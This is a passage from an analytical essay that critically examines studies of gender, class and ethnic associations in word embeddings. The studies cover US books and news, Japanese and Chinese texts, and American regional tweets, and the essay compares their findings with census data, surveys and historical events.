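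The choice of occupations also affects how closely embeddings match labour statistics. Caliskan and colleagues drew theirs from current statistics. Garg and colleagues needed jobs that they could follow through a century of census records, so their list includes "blacksmith", "sailor", "mason" and "secretary". Most secretaries are women, but newspapers often write about secretaries of state and secretaries-general, who were men for most of history. In the Google News embedding, "secretary" leaned further towards men, relative to the share of women in the job, than any other occupation. Sutton and colleagues also found it among the ten or so most male occupations in their embedding. Caliskan and colleagues' list, which produced the correlation of 0.90, does not include the word.

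None of this makes the 0.90 correlation a fluke. When Caliskan and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Google News embedding, the occupations' gender scores correlated at 0.88 with those from the embedding trained on web pages. But the correlation with the census depends on the words, text and formula used, and a researcher who made different choices could have reported a much weaker one.

The match is even weaker for ethnicity. Garg and colleagues used 20 surnames each to represent Hispanic, Asian and white Americans, and compared the Google News embedding with the 2010 census. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic workers and 0.065 for Asian workers, which is barely distinguishable from zero (p = 0.041). They left out Black Americans because the most common surnames of Black and white Americans are nearly the same.

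The surnames may explain much of the weak correlation. The Asian list includes Wang, Kim, Singh and Khan, and many people in the news with those names live in Asia. The ten occupations closest to the Asian surnames included "official" and "secretary", alongside "professor", "physicist" and "engineer". Garg and colleagues attribute the academic jobs to the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority", but "official" and "secretary" seem more likely to refer to politicians in Beijing or Seoul. If so, the American census is the wrong benchmark for these names, and a low r² is weak evidence about whether the embedding reflects facts.

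Researchers can guard against accidental matches by checking that an embedding does not predict unrelated statistics. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026), which uses statistics from around 2018, does this for whole societies instead of occupations. The gender associations of political words correlated with measures of women's political power but only weakly with gaps in health and education. Those of words about work and intellect correlated with economic gaps and little else. A general tendency of some societies to write more about women could not easily produce such a selective pattern.

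### Fact against stereotype

People's ideas about occupations also match the census, so an embedding that matches it could reflect either those ideas or the census figures themselves. Garg and colleagues compared the two explanations. They used ratings collected for *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), for which ten online workers per occupation had judged whether the word carried a gender stereotype. For 44 occupations they had a rating, a census share and a score from the Google News embedding.

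The ratings predicted the embedding better than the census did, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452. This suggests that the embedding is closer to the stereotype, but the ratings and the census are so strongly correlated that the comparison needs a second step.

That step uses residuals, the parts of values that a fitted line fails to predict. Suppose the line from census share to embedding score predicts 0.10 for an occupation with 90% women, and "nurse" actually scores 0.16. Its residual is 0.06, meaning that the word is more feminine than the share of women in nursing predicts. Garg and colleagues calculated residuals for every occupation's embedding score and then for the ratings, using census share as the predictor both times. The two sets of residuals correlated at 0.811, whereas they would be unrelated if the embedding differed from the census only through random noise. Occupations that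 people rate as more feminine than the share of women in them predicts also tend to score as more feminine than predicted in the embedding.

That figure is probably too high, however. Correlating two sets of residuals gives the same result as this formula, in which E is the embedding score, R the rating and C the census share:

corr(E, R given C) = [corr(E, R) − corr(E, C) × corr(R, C)] / √[(1 − corr(E, C)²)(1 − corr(R, C)²)]

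The published r² values correspond to correlations of 0.81 between embeddings and ratings and 0.67 between embeddings and census shares. If all the calculations cover the same occupations, the published residual correlation of 0.811 is possible only if ratings and census shares correlate at about 0.38 or, implausibly, 0.96. The figures in the preprint imply that they correlate at about 0.8, which would make the residual correlation 0.61. In the preprint, Garg and colleagues reported a residual correlation of 0.65, using log-odds instead of percentages. This figure is safer because it fits their other numbers, and it is still strong enough to support the conclusion.

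The residuals also include associations that few people would recognise as common stereotypes. In the preprint, "nurse", "housekeeper" and "librarian" are among the most feminine words relative to their workforces, and "mechanic" and "carpenter" are among the most masculine, as stereotypes would predict. But "sailor" and "judge" are also more feminine than their workforces, and "secretary" is more masculine.

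The preprint has a further test that Garg and colleagues left out of the main text of the published article. A joint regression predicts the embedding score from both quantities at once:

score = a + b × rating + c × census share

The coefficient b shows how the score changes with the rating among occupations with the same share of women, and c shows how it changes with the share of women among occupations with the same rating. The ratings remained a significant predictor (p < 0.00001), but adding the census share of women did not detectably improve the prediction (p > 0.2). Garg and colleagues concluded that the embedding is "more closely aligned with human stereotypes than with actual occupation participation".

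That is a fair description of this embedding and these 44 words. But the ratings have an advantage over the census in predicting the embedding, because the ratings and the embedding both respond to a word, while the census counts people in a category. Garg and colleagues matched words to categories by hand, merging chemical and electrical engineers into "engineer" and counting chemists under both "chemist" and "scientist". The news articles also cover several years and many countries, while the census figures cover one country in one year. Errors in a predictor weaken its apparent effect, and a second predictor that correlates with it will seem to account for what the first no longer explains. The census may therefore have failed in the joint regression partly because it measures a different workforce from the one the news articles describe.

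Researchers now also use both benchmarks for language models. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) uses labour statistics alongside human ratings for 106 occupations, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses US labour statistics for 2025.

### Why the regression cannot identify the cause

Even with perfect data, the joint regression would not show that facts about the workforce are irrelevant to the embedding. If people learned who does which job by looking around them, and then wrote according to what they had learned, the workforce would be the ultimate cause of the word counts but would influence them only through people's beliefs. In a regression that included those beliefs, the workforce would explain nothing more, which is what Garg and colleagues found.

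Stereotypes can also influence employment. If girls grow up hearing that engineering is for men, fewer of them become engineers, and the labour statistics come to match the stereotype. An embedding that reflected only stereotypes would then still match those statistics. Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes and employment gaps may reinforce each other. The raters presumably read the news, so they may also have picked up some of their sense of what is stereotypical from the kind of text used to train the embedding.

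Under all these accounts, embeddings should correlate with the census and more closely with the ratings. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need a case where the workforce changed but beliefs did not, or the reverse. Japan after 1945 looks like a promising case, because the American-led occupation introduced legal equality for women within a few years. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained a separate embedding on Japanese books and magazines for each year of the twentieth century and tracked 18 occupations across them.

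On average, the occupations' scores leaned towards men for most of the century. They showed no significant trend before 1945 and became steadily more feminine afterwards. "Lawyer" was the most masculine and "geisha" the most feminine. Across all occupations and census years, the scores correlated at 0.364 with women's share of the workers, an r² of 0.13, similar to the weaker decades in the American data. This extends the basic finding to another language, but the p-value of 0.001 overstates the strength of the evidence because the calculation treats up to nine censuses of the same occupation as separate cases.

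Sakai and colleagues set out to test whether changes in an occupation's score follow changes in its workforce. The pooled correlation could come entirely from lasting differences between jobs such as lawyer and geisha, so it does not test this. When they analysed each occupation separately, none of the correlations was significant, which is unsurprising with at most nine data points per occupation. They conclude that the postwar trends might reflect the legal reforms, the entry of women into work and politics, or a wider change in how people wrote about women. They add that historical embeddings alone cannot separate these causes.

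## Wealth, femininity and education in a century of American books

In the published version of *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues used embeddings of American books to trace how ideas about wealth, work, schooling and taste related to one another over the twentieth century. Economic historians have figures on income, wealth and education for much of that period, which can be compared with the embeddings. Two results seem to contradict those figures, and a third agrees with them.

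### Angles between axes

The researchers trained a separate skip-gram embedding on the books of each decade from 1900–1909 to 1990–1999. In each embedding, they used pairs of opposed words to build seven axes: affluence, employment (owner or boss against worker), status, education, cultivation (refined against boorish), morality and gender. They took the word pairs from five thesauri, including two from the early 1900s to cover old terms such as "penurious".

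The main measure is the cosine between two axes, such as wealth and education. It is positive if words near the rich end of the first also tend to lie near the educated end of the second, and zero if the two ideas are unrelated in the text.

These cosines are small even for ideas that seem closely related. In their preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues compared the gender axis with 442 pairs of opposites in American books from 1890 to 1910. The pair most closely aligned with it, "rugged" and "delicate", had a cosine of only 0.22. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.06, positive or negative, so the gap between a strong association and none is small.

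To measure the uncertainty, the researchers split each decade's text into 20 parts, trained an embedding on each part and recorded how much the cosines varied. They set aside the most extreme deviation on each side and scaled the rest down, because the full text is 20 times larger than a part. A deviation of 0.02 in the parts becomes 0.02/√20 = 0.0045 in the 90% interval. A narrow interval means the result does not depend on a few unusual passages. The interval does not account for an unsuitable list of word pairs or an unrepresentative collection of books, since all 20 parts share those problems.

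Most of the cosines between axes changed little in a hundred years. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close to one another and almost unrelated to employment. Individual words moved more. Their positions on an axis in one decade usually correlated at above 0.9 with their positions in the next, but the correlation between the 1900s and the 1990s was only 0.6 to 0.7.

### Why affluence leans feminine

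In the 2019 article, the affluence axis leans weakly towards the feminine end of the gender axis throughout the century. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that sociologists would expect the opposite, because American men earned more and controlled more wealth than women.

The historical figures mostly support that premise. The economic historian Claudia Goldin summarises the data on work and earnings in an article for the economics website Econlib. *Women, Wealth and Mobility* (Edlund and Kopczuk, 2007) uses estate tax returns to estimate who belonged to the richest 0.01% of Americans.

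| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 25–44 in paid work | 15% (1890) | 47% (1970) | 76% (2000) |
| Women's full-time earnings relative to men's | 46% (1890) | 60% (1950–1980) | 74% (1994) |
| Women's share of the richest 0.01% | 25% (1925) | nearly 50% (1969) | 33% (2000) |

Men were ahead on every measure, although women came close to parity among the very richest in the late 1960s. Edlund and Kopczuk attribute that peak to inheritance. In their account, men made most of the large fortunes, but daughters and widows inherited them, as did sons.

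It is less clear that these are the right figures to compare with an angle between two axes. Under Ethayarajh and colleagues' idealised formula, a projection is a log-ratio of co-occurrence rates. Subtracting the formula for "poor" from the formula for "rich" gives

(rich − poor)·(woman − man) = constant × log [ n(rich, woman) × n(poor, man) / (n(rich, man) × n(poor, woman)) ]

where n(rich, woman) is the number of times the two words occur near each other. Suppose "rich" occurs 300 times near "man" and 100 times near "woman", while "poor" occurs 600 times near "man" and 100 times near "woman". The ratio is (100 × 600) / (300 × 100) = 2, and its logarithm is 0.69. Affluence leans feminine in this text, even though it mentions rich men three times as often as rich women.

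The angle therefore depends on whether the women in books are more often rich than poor, compared with the men. The wife of a wealthy man lived in a wealthy household whether or not she owned any of it, and a novelist would probably describe them both as rich. If every couple counted as equally rich, the axes would be nearly perpendicular. The feminine lean still needs an explanation, but it departs less from the facts than a comparison with men's and women's earnings suggests. One possible explanation is reporting bias, since authors may have written about society ladies and ignored laundresses, while writing about both rich and poor men.

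The choice of word pairs is another possible explanation. The affluence axis uses 42 pairs, and in nearly half of them the "rich" word usually describes goods, places or prices, as "precious", "exquisite", "sumptuous", "plush" and "costly" do. Kozlowski and colleagues report that the ten nouns closest to the rich end in the 1900s included "fragrance", "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", all strongly feminine. Writers call jewels precious and perfume exquisite, so these nouns would be close to the rich end even if nobody associated women with money. An axis built only from words such as "wealthy", "moneyed" and "propertied" would be a better match for statistics on wealth.

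### The link that faded, or did not

In the preprint, femininity and high class were associated until about the middle of the century, after which the association weakened until the two axes were almost at right angles. The article instead describes the association as persistent.

Both versions use Google's collection of American books and the same ten pairs of gender words, but the preprint's class axis has only eight pairs, most of them plain terms such as "rich" and "poor" or "affluence" and "poverty". The longer list, with its many words for luxury, is the most likely reason for the difference. In books, women may have lost their association with high social position while perfume and jewels remained both expensive and feminine. The researchers published their code, so anyone could easily test this explanation by removing the luxury words from the longer list.

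If the preprint is right about the trend, the weakening of the association between femininity and wealth is a more striking mismatch with social facts than the association itself. It weakened over decades in which women entered paid work in large numbers. Kozlowski and colleagues call this surprising, since femininity might have been expected to become more upper-class as women earned their own incomes. According to Econlib, women's relative earnings stayed flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose, so they did not fall as the association weakened.

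But women's entry into paid work could also have caused the decline. A woman who did not need a job was a sign of a prosperous household, and such women became rarer. Books that mentioned more typists, nurses and saleswomen would have shown women with ordinary incomes more often, which would have lowered the ratio in the formula. The trend contradicts the statistics on earnings but fits those on employment. Without a survey of what Americans believed in 1930 or 1970, nobody can tell whether the trend followed earnings, employment, or only a change in what people wrote about.

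The preprint also compares class with several individual pairs of opposites. Early in the century, high class was associated with "beautiful", "graceful" and "fine". These associations weakened, and class became more closely associated with "educated" and "employed". Kozlowski and colleagues interpret this as the decline of an aristocratic image of wealth and the rise of the educated technocrat.

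### Owners and workers

Kozlowski and colleagues find that the employment axis is only weakly related to affluence throughout the century, far less than cultivation and status are. This looks like another departure from fact, because owning a business is one of the main ways to become rich, but they compare the result with what sociologists think about wealth and give no figures for the incomes of owners and employees.

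The axis is also a poor measure of ownership. Of its 20 word pairs, eight have a manager, director, foreman, supervisor or superintendent at the upper end. People in these jobs give orders but may own nothing, and foremen were seldom rich. In the first two decades of the century, the words closest to the owner's end included "lords", "governor", "earl" and "bishop". By the 1980s and 1990s, "speculator" and "mogul" had replaced them. The early axis seems to have measured authority and formal rank at least as much as business ownership, so its weak link with affluence is not surprising.

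Better evidence comes from a second set of embeddings, which Kozlowski and colleagues trained on twentieth-century articles from 121 English-language sociology journals. In the second half of the century, affluence in these journals was more closely associated with masculinity than with femininity, and it became strongly associated with employment. Both results fit the sociologists' picture of the economy and differ from the results for books in general.

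The two collections covered the same century and mostly the same society, so the economy cannot explain why their results differ. The difference must come from what the writers chose to write about or from the much smaller amount of text in the journals (47 million words for the 1900s, against 30 billion in the books). Sociologists wrote about pay gaps and the power of employers, while novelists wrote about jewels. An embedding can match economic facts when its training text covers them, but the same method applied to other books can give the opposite sign.

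### Education and affluence

The clearest change reported in the article is in education. The education axis was only weakly related to affluence in the 1900s, but by the 1990s it was closer to affluence than any other axis was.

An educated person was often also a refined one, so education might have seemed affluent merely because refinement did. Kozlowski and colleagues used a regression to separate the two. For each decade, they took the 50,000 most common words and predicted each word's position on the affluence axis from its positions on the other two:

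affluence = a + b × cultivation + c × education

The coefficient c shows whether, of two equally refined words, the more educated one also tends to be the richer one. When all three positions are on a standard scale, it depends on three correlations:

c = [corr(A, E) − corr(A, C) × corr(C, E)] / [1 − corr(C, E)²]

Here A is affluence, E education and C cultivation. Suppose affluence and cultivation correlate at 0.5, cultivation and education at 0.6, and education and affluence at 0.25. Then c is (0.25 − 0.30) / 0.64 = −0.08. It is negative, even though education and affluence are positively correlated, because their correlation is lower than the 0.30 that their correlations with cultivation would predict. If education and affluence instead correlate at 0.45 and the other correlations stay the same, c is 0.23.

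These numbers are invented, but the real coefficients changed in the same way. In the first half of the century c was slightly negative, and by the 1990s it was strongly positive. The researchers warn against reading c as a causal effect, since a word's positions on the three axes all come from one embedding and are not independent.

They then compared the books with the census. For each decade with census data, they calculated how strongly an occupation's average income correlated with its workers' average years of schooling. This correlation rose markedly between 1950 and 2000. The correlation between the same occupations' positions on the affluence and education axes also rose from the 1950s. Across all 50,000 words, the correlation between positions on these axes was lower but followed a similar path.

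The text and the facts do agree here, but the evidence comes from a few decades in which both series rose. Many things rose in the United States between 1950 and 2000, so a shared upward trend is weak evidence that one caused the other. A stronger test would use occupations in which schooling and pay diverged.

The first half of the century is harder to check because the 1940 census was the first to ask about both wages and education (Goldin and Katz, 1999, *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century*). Kozlowski and colleagues cite historical work to argue that schooling mattered much less for a person's economic position before then.

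Yet employers were already rewarding education. *The Rising (and then Declining) Significance of Gender* (Goldin, 2002) describes how the growth of office work raised demand for people with a high school education. Fewer than 10% of 18-year-olds finished high school in 1910, but 35% did outside the South by 1930. By the 1930s, the vast majority of firms hiring office workers required a diploma. These jobs paid relatively well but did not make people rich, which may be why education and affluence were still not closely associated in books. Or the books may have lagged behind the labour market by a few decades.

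New words could also have produced part of the trend, but probably not all of it. The researchers left out a word pair in any decade when one of its words was too rare, so the pairs that defined the affluence axis changed over time. "Privileged" and "underprivileged", for example, entered only late in the century. Writers often use "underprivileged" and "disadvantaged" about schoolchildren, which would pull the poor end of the axis towards words for a lack of education. But the preprint's shorter list contains neither word, and its class axis also moved towards education, although the preprint did not separate education from cultivation.

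### Explanations that came after the results

Kozlowski and colleagues draw on Thorstein Veblen to explain why affluence is associated with femininity. Veblen, an economist, wrote in 1899 that rich men displayed their wealth through the clothes and leisure of their wives and daughters. They also cite the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, who found that people in the early twentieth century regarded women's money as "pin money" for small luxuries and men's as money for necessities. To explain the weak link between ownership and affluence, they cite Pierre Bourdieu and Karl Marx, who argued in different ways that people see the outward signs of class, such as taste and possessions, but not the economic relations that produce it.

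The researchers found a result that contradicted the usual expectation and then looked for a theory that fitted it, rather than deriving predictions from these theories and testing them. They could just as easily have cited men's higher earnings if affluence had leaned masculine, or Marx's account of capital if ownership had been close to affluence.

The list of perfumes and jewels is the only direct evidence they offer for Veblen's explanation, and the words used to define the axis would produce that list even if the explanation were wrong. Veblen's theory is about display, so a proper test could compare words about spending with words about owning, such as "landlord" or "shareholder". If the theory is correct, the spending words should lean strongly feminine and the owning words only weakly or not at all.

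The evidence supports the idea of hidden economic relations somewhat better. If the idea is right, people who study those relations should connect ownership with wealth more than other writers do, and the sociology journals fit this. But sociologists would write about owners and wealth together even if nothing were hidden from everyone else.

Kozlowski and colleagues themselves warn about such explanations. By the end of the century, "patient" and "expectancy" were among the words closest to the worker's end of the employment axis. They decline to explain this result because it may be a statistical fluke, though they note that one could invent a reason, such as that people had come to see workers as prone to illness and injury.

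"Patient" may lean toward the lower end of the employment pairs simply because medical writing mentions hospital staff and patients together. Four of the 20 pairs have "staff" at the lower end, as in "manager" and "staff". Dropping those four pairs would show whether this is the cause.

Kozlowski and colleagues were less cautious in the preprint. "Wilderness" leaned upper-class in American books from 1890 to 1910 and slightly lower-class in British ones, and they connected this with the frontier and the first national parks. The evidence for this explanation is no better than for the one about sick workers, though the explanation is more appealing.

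### Whose culture is in Google Books

Google's collection draws on about 6% of all books ever published. Researchers can download only a list of phrases of up to five words, with the number of times each occurred in each year. Kozlowski and colleagues used only the five-word phrases, which Google includes if they occur more than 40 times in the whole collection. This threshold keeps stock phrases but excludes an unusual sentence that appears in one novel. The data therefore suit a search for widely shared associations, but lack most of what is particular to a small group or a single author.

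The researchers limit their conclusions to the "literary public," but even that may overstate what the collection represents, because it includes government documents and technical reports as well as novels. Phrase counts reflect what publishers printed and libraries kept, not how many people read it. The researchers also concede that pooling the texts evens out differences between groups. If factory owners and trade unionists wrote about wealth in opposite ways, the embedding would average their views into one that neither group held.

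The mix of books can also change over time. Kozlowski and colleagues respond in the preprint that a word's embedding depends on the words around it, so it matters little whether people write about something more or less often. In support, they projected the most popular boys' and girls' names of each decade onto the gender axis, which separated them almost perfectly throughout the century. The few exceptions included "Virginia", which is also a state.

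Names are an easy test, however, because "he" and "she" follow them in every kind of book. Words about class are harder because the words around them vary with the kind of book. "Rich" appears near different words in a government survey than in a romance, just as "patient" does in a medical report and a novel. If technical and academic works make up a growing share of the collection, the average context of such words will change even if no author writes differently. Some of education's rise could have happened this way, as academics wrote more of the books. Repeating the analysis on fiction alone would help settle whether it did.

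The axes that matter most for these results also have little outside support. Class ratings in the 59-item survey correlated at 0.53 with the affluence axis in recent books, but neither the people in that survey nor the college students who rated words in 1958 were asked how educated, refined or boss-like a word seemed. The claim that the public came to see education as a sign of wealth in its own right therefore depends on axes that no one has compared with the public's ratings.

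## Asian Americans and Muslims in print: associations that move with events

When Garg and colleagues moved from occupations to adjectives, they no longer had official figures to compare their embeddings with, because no census counts how many people are barbaric, passive or sensitive. For stereotypes of Asians and Muslims, they mostly checked whether associations changed at the times they would be expected to, given historical events.

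### From "barbaric" to "passive"

For each decade's embedding, Garg and colleagues found the adjectives most strongly associated with Asian surnames relative to white surnames. They used the same 20 Asian surnames as for occupations, most of them Chinese. The top ten adjectives for the 1910s include "barbaric", "monstrous", "hateful" and "cruel", while the top ten for the 1990s include "passive", "sensitive", "inhibited" and "complacent". They describe this as a shift from words for outsiders to the present stereotype of Asian Americans. The lists only partly fit that description. The 1990s list also includes "active", "forceful" and "dissolute", and the 1950s list still includes "venomous" and "predatory", although they say the harsh words began to give way in that decade.

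To find when the change happened, they scored a long list of adjectives in every decade and correlated each decade's scores with every other's. The pattern of correlations shifted sharply between the 1950s and 1960s (p = 0.011) and between the 1970s and 1980s (p < 0.001), with no other significant shifts. They link the first shift to the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965, which led to a steep rise in Asian immigration, and the second to the emergence of a second generation born in the United States.

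These breaks must come mostly from adjectives other than the words for outsiders. The association of those words with Asian surnames declined steadily through the century, except around the Second World War.

As in the occupation analysis, the surnames are a loose proxy for Asian Americans. In American books of the 1910s, "Khan" probably referred to Genghis or Kublai more often than to an immigrant, and "Kim" could refer to Rudyard Kipling's popular novel. Some of the association with "barbaric" and "cruel" may therefore come from writing about Mongol conquerors, which American immigration law would not explain. Repeating the analysis with one surname removed at a time would show how much this matters.

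### The Princeton surveys

Surveys of Princeton University students give some evidence of what people believed. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, psychologists asked students there to pick the traits most typical of ten ethnic groups, including the Chinese. A trait's score is the percentage of students who picked it. Garg and colleagues compared these scores with the embeddings of the same decades, this time using only Chinese surnames. The r² was 0.146 (p = 0.023) for the level of each stereotype and 0.472 (p = 0.014) for the change between 1933 and 1969.

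The embeddings may match changes better than levels because students judged whether a trait fitted the Chinese, while the embedding score compares Chinese surnames with white ones. If students thought both groups industrious, "industrious" would score high in the survey and near zero in the embedding. Subtracting the 1933 scores from the 1969 scores removes this mismatch, provided it stays constant.

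The better result rests on very few words. In a simple regression with n words,

t² = r² × (n − 2) / (1 − r²)

An r² of 0.472 gives the published p-value only if n = 12 (t = 2.99). A correlation of 0.69 from 12 words has a 95% interval from about 0.19 to 0.90, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The comparison was also limited to traits that psychologists had reported in 1933, so it could detect an old stereotype fading but not a new one forming. It stops in 1969, before the stronger of the two breaks, and it provides no support for "passive" and "sensitive".

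### How many events fit a break

Garg and colleagues call their historical analysis exploratory and say they are not trying to establish causes. But elsewhere they make a causal claim, writing that the analysis shows how "external events changed attitudes".

A break between books from the 1950s and books from the 1960s could have a cause anywhere in those twenty years, or earlier, since books take time to write. For Asians, that period includes the Korean War, the 1952 law that opened citizenship to all Asian immigrants, Hawaii's statehood, the 1965 Act, the escalation in Vietnam and the start of China's Cultural Revolution. Other events fit the timing better than the 1965 Act. More than half of the 1960s had passed when it became law, so new immigrants could have influenced only the last few years of that decade's books. If they were the cause, one would expect the break between the 1960s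 and 1970s, where the test found nothing significant.

A match in timing is less impressive the more matches a researcher would have accepted. Nine decades have eight boundaries between them. Suppose a historian could find a plausible event for six of the eight. If two breaks fell at random on two different boundaries, the probability that the historian could explain both would be 6/8 × 5/7, or 54%. If the historian had instead named two boundaries beforehand, the probability that the breaks would fall on those two by chance would be 2/8 × 1/7, or 3.6%.

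The same problem arises with the other groups in the study, since history can apparently explain both a sharp break and the lack of one. Russian surnames show a large shift in the 1950s, which Garg and colleagues attribute to the Cold War. Hispanic surnames show no sharp break, which they explain by saying that no single event dominated Hispanic immigration.

The Hispanic surnames are still useful as a control, because a fault in the embeddings of the 1960s or 1980s should have affected their associations too. Jones and colleagues (2019) used a more thorough control in their study of gender associations. They grouped randomly chosen words into artificial "concepts" and measured how much the associations between them changed from decade to decade. The same test on random lists of 20 names would show how often a meaningless list produces breaks as large as those for the Asian surnames.

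### Islam and terrorism in the New York Times

Garg and colleagues also trained embeddings on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005. They measured whether words such as "terror", "bomb" and "violence" were closer to words for Islam, such as "mosque", or to words for Christianity, such as "church". The terrorism words were closer to the Islam words throughout, and more so after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and after September 11, 2001.

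The events are a much more convincing explanation here, because the newspaper covered both attacks at length. The timing is still imprecise, since each embedding covers three years and the one labelled 2000 includes the last months of 2001.

More seriously, an embedding does not separate attackers from victims. In February 1994 an Israeli settler shot dead 29 Muslims at prayer in a mosque in Hebron. Reports of that massacre would have moved "mosque" towards "violence" just as reports about the World Trade Center did, and both sets of reports fall in the same part of the curve. News coverage often shows the same group in both roles. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias in New York Times* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) examined articles published by that newspaper and Fox News between 2012 and 2022, and found that in articles with Middle Eastern victims, the perpetrators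 were often Middle Eastern too.

### Why an event is not a rate

The rise after 2001 was a response to a real event, the September 11 attacks, but it did not measure how common terrorism is among Muslims. Nineteen of the world's more than one billion Muslims hijacked the planes, fewer than one in 50 million.

Suppose a newspaper prints "bomb" near "mosque" 200 times and near "church" 100 times in the year before an attack, and 2,000 and 100 times in the year after. If "mosque" and "church" are equally common overall, the log-ratio in Ethayarajh and colleagues' idealised formula rises from log 2 = 0.69 to log 20 = 3.00, although the share of Muslims who have ever attacked anyone has hardly changed.

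Calculating the rate of violence among Muslims requires counting those who did nothing violent. News about terrorism almost never mentions them, because ordinary life is not newsworthy, while thousands of articles cover the same few violent people. Occupations are a more favourable case. Writers mention ordinary nurses and refer to them as "she" or "he", so the text has at least some chance of reflecting women's share of the job.

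Shares of coverage can be misread in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 95.4% of Fox's articles on terrorism concerned Middle Eastern people or groups. This is different from the probability that a Middle Eastern person is a terrorist, which counting articles cannot measure. A language model assigned the topics and ethnic groups, so the 95.4% could be inflated if the model associates terrorism with the Middle East, although human coders checked samples.

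*Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events* (Lugos and Gruppi, 2026) analyses 126,602 online news articles and reports that sudden events typically brought a surge of articles and an early shift in meaning, followed by a gradual return towards the baseline. Treating the association as a measure of danger would therefore imply that the danger passes when news coverage fades.

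### Two hundred years of group stereotypes

A later study contradicts Garg and colleagues' finding that books came to describe Asians more positively. In *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022) used English-language books from 1800 to 1999 to study 14 groups, including Asian, Black, Irish, old and poor people. For each decade, they found the ten traits most closely associated with a group relative to a comparison group, then averaged present-day ratings of how positive those traits are.

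On average, only about a third of the top ten traits stayed on the list from one decade to the next, but the new words were usually about as favourable or unfavourable as the old ones. Nine of the 14 groups showed no significant trend in favourability over 200 years, but Asians showed a significant downward trend. The 1990s list for Asians includes "egotistical", "gullible", "suave", "fussy" and "glum". It shares no adjectives with Garg and colleagues' list for the same decade, even though both teams used ready-made embeddings of digitised books from the same source.

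Garg and colleagues used surnames, whereas Charlesworth and colleagues used names for the groups themselves, such as "European" and "Caucasian" for white people. Books may describe people with surnames such as Wong differently from Asians in general. The two teams also chose adjectives from different lists.

The list for the 1990s may not reveal much about Asians, because seven of its ten traits also appear in the list for Native Americans. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that lists for non-white groups may overlap because writers disparaged those groups in similar ways. But every score is a difference from the score for white people, so a trait far from "European" and "Caucasian" will rank high for every other group. "Glum" and "fussy" are colloquial, while "European" appears mostly in academic and political writing, and this difference in register alone might produce the overlap.

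The stable ratings also conflict with the Princeton surveys. The share of students who picked "lazy" for Black Americans fell from 75% in 1933 to 11% in the 2000s, but the traits associated with Black people in books did not become significantly more positive. Charlesworth and colleagues think students had grown reluctant to admit stereotypes, which may well be true. They also acknowledge that books lag behind opinion and that reprints carry old views into later decades. Garg and colleagues had used agreement with the same series of surveys to validate their embeddings. By that standard, this disagreement should count against embeddings, at least until someone has independent evidence that the students were hiding their views.

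### Japan and China

Sakai and colleagues had less freedom to choose an event after seeing their results, because they built their test around a single year, 1945. Besides the 18 occupations, they tracked 551 words about work, 35 about politics and 85 about the home. They expected the work and politics words to change more, since the postwar reforms dealt with employment and voting. Both groups moved towards men before 1945 and towards women afterwards, and the change of direction was significant for each (p < 0.001), but not for the words about the home (p = 0.092).

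This is better evidence than an explanation found after the fact, but no other year was tested, and a turning point in 1935 or 1955 might have fitted just as well. The two trends also nearly cancel out. The score for work fell by 0.00017 a year for 44 years, or 0.0075 in total, and then rose by 0.000157 a year for 52 years, or 0.0082. Unless the score jumped in 1945 itself, words for work were about as masculine in 1998 as in 1900, even though Japanese women had gained the vote and legal equality at work in between.

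The sharpest break in associations appears in China during the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976). Ma, Peng and Zhu (2025), in *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China*, trained an embedding for each year of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, from 1950 to 2019. Associations between groups and traits normally correlated above 0.8 from one year to the next, but correlations involving the Cultural Revolution years dropped below 0.4.

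The Party controlled the newspaper, so there is little doubt about what caused the break, but the break is not evidence that readers changed their minds. Ma and colleagues therefore present their results as a history of how the state portrayed social groups.

Even the portrayal of women is hard to interpret. The average rating of the ten traits most associated with women fell from 1.70 in the 1960s to −0.57 in the 1970s, then recovered to 1.05 in the 1980s. The list for the 1970s includes "evil" and "shameless", but also "filial", "loyal" and a term translated as "mediocre" that is also the name of a Confucian doctrine. The Party campaigned against Confucius in 1973 and 1974. Articles condemning Confucian contempt for women would put such words near "woman", just as articles sharing that contempt would.

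Which groups the Cultural Revolution affected most also depends on the measure. The ratings of the top ten traits associated with women and the poor changed dramatically over the decades, while those for young people and ethnic minorities stayed much the same. The yearly correlations, which use the whole pattern of traits, show the clearest disruption for young people and ethnic minorities and relative stability for women and the poor.

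## Comparing regions and countries: when measured prejudice was name frequency

Researchers can compare places as well as decades by training an embedding on text from each region or country. If the scores rise and fall with a survey of attitudes, they seem to measure a real difference between the places. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) found such a match for racial prejudice in American cities, but traced it to how often Black names occurred in local tweets.

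### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

The researchers collected 1.12 billion tweets posted between 2010 and 2014 in 214 US metropolitan areas. A typical area had about 615,000 tweets, too few to train a reliable embedding on their own. So they trained a baseline embedding on about a million tweets from all the areas, then made a copy for each area and continued training it on 500,000 tweets from that area.

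They ran a WEAT on each area's embedding, using the same first names and the same pleasant and unpleasant words as Caliskan and colleagues. A high score means that pleasant words are associated more with white names and unpleasant words more with Black names.

They compared the scores with five outside measures. Implicit bias is an area's average result on the Implicit Association Test, and explicit bias is how much more warmly people say they feel towards white Americans than towards Black Americans. Racial resentment is measured with a survey scale, and opposition to affirmative action is measured in surveys of white respondents. Residential segregation is the proportion of one group that would have to move for the area to have no segregation.

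The table shows how much each measure changes, in standard deviations, when the WEAT score rises by one standard deviation. The standard controls are poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

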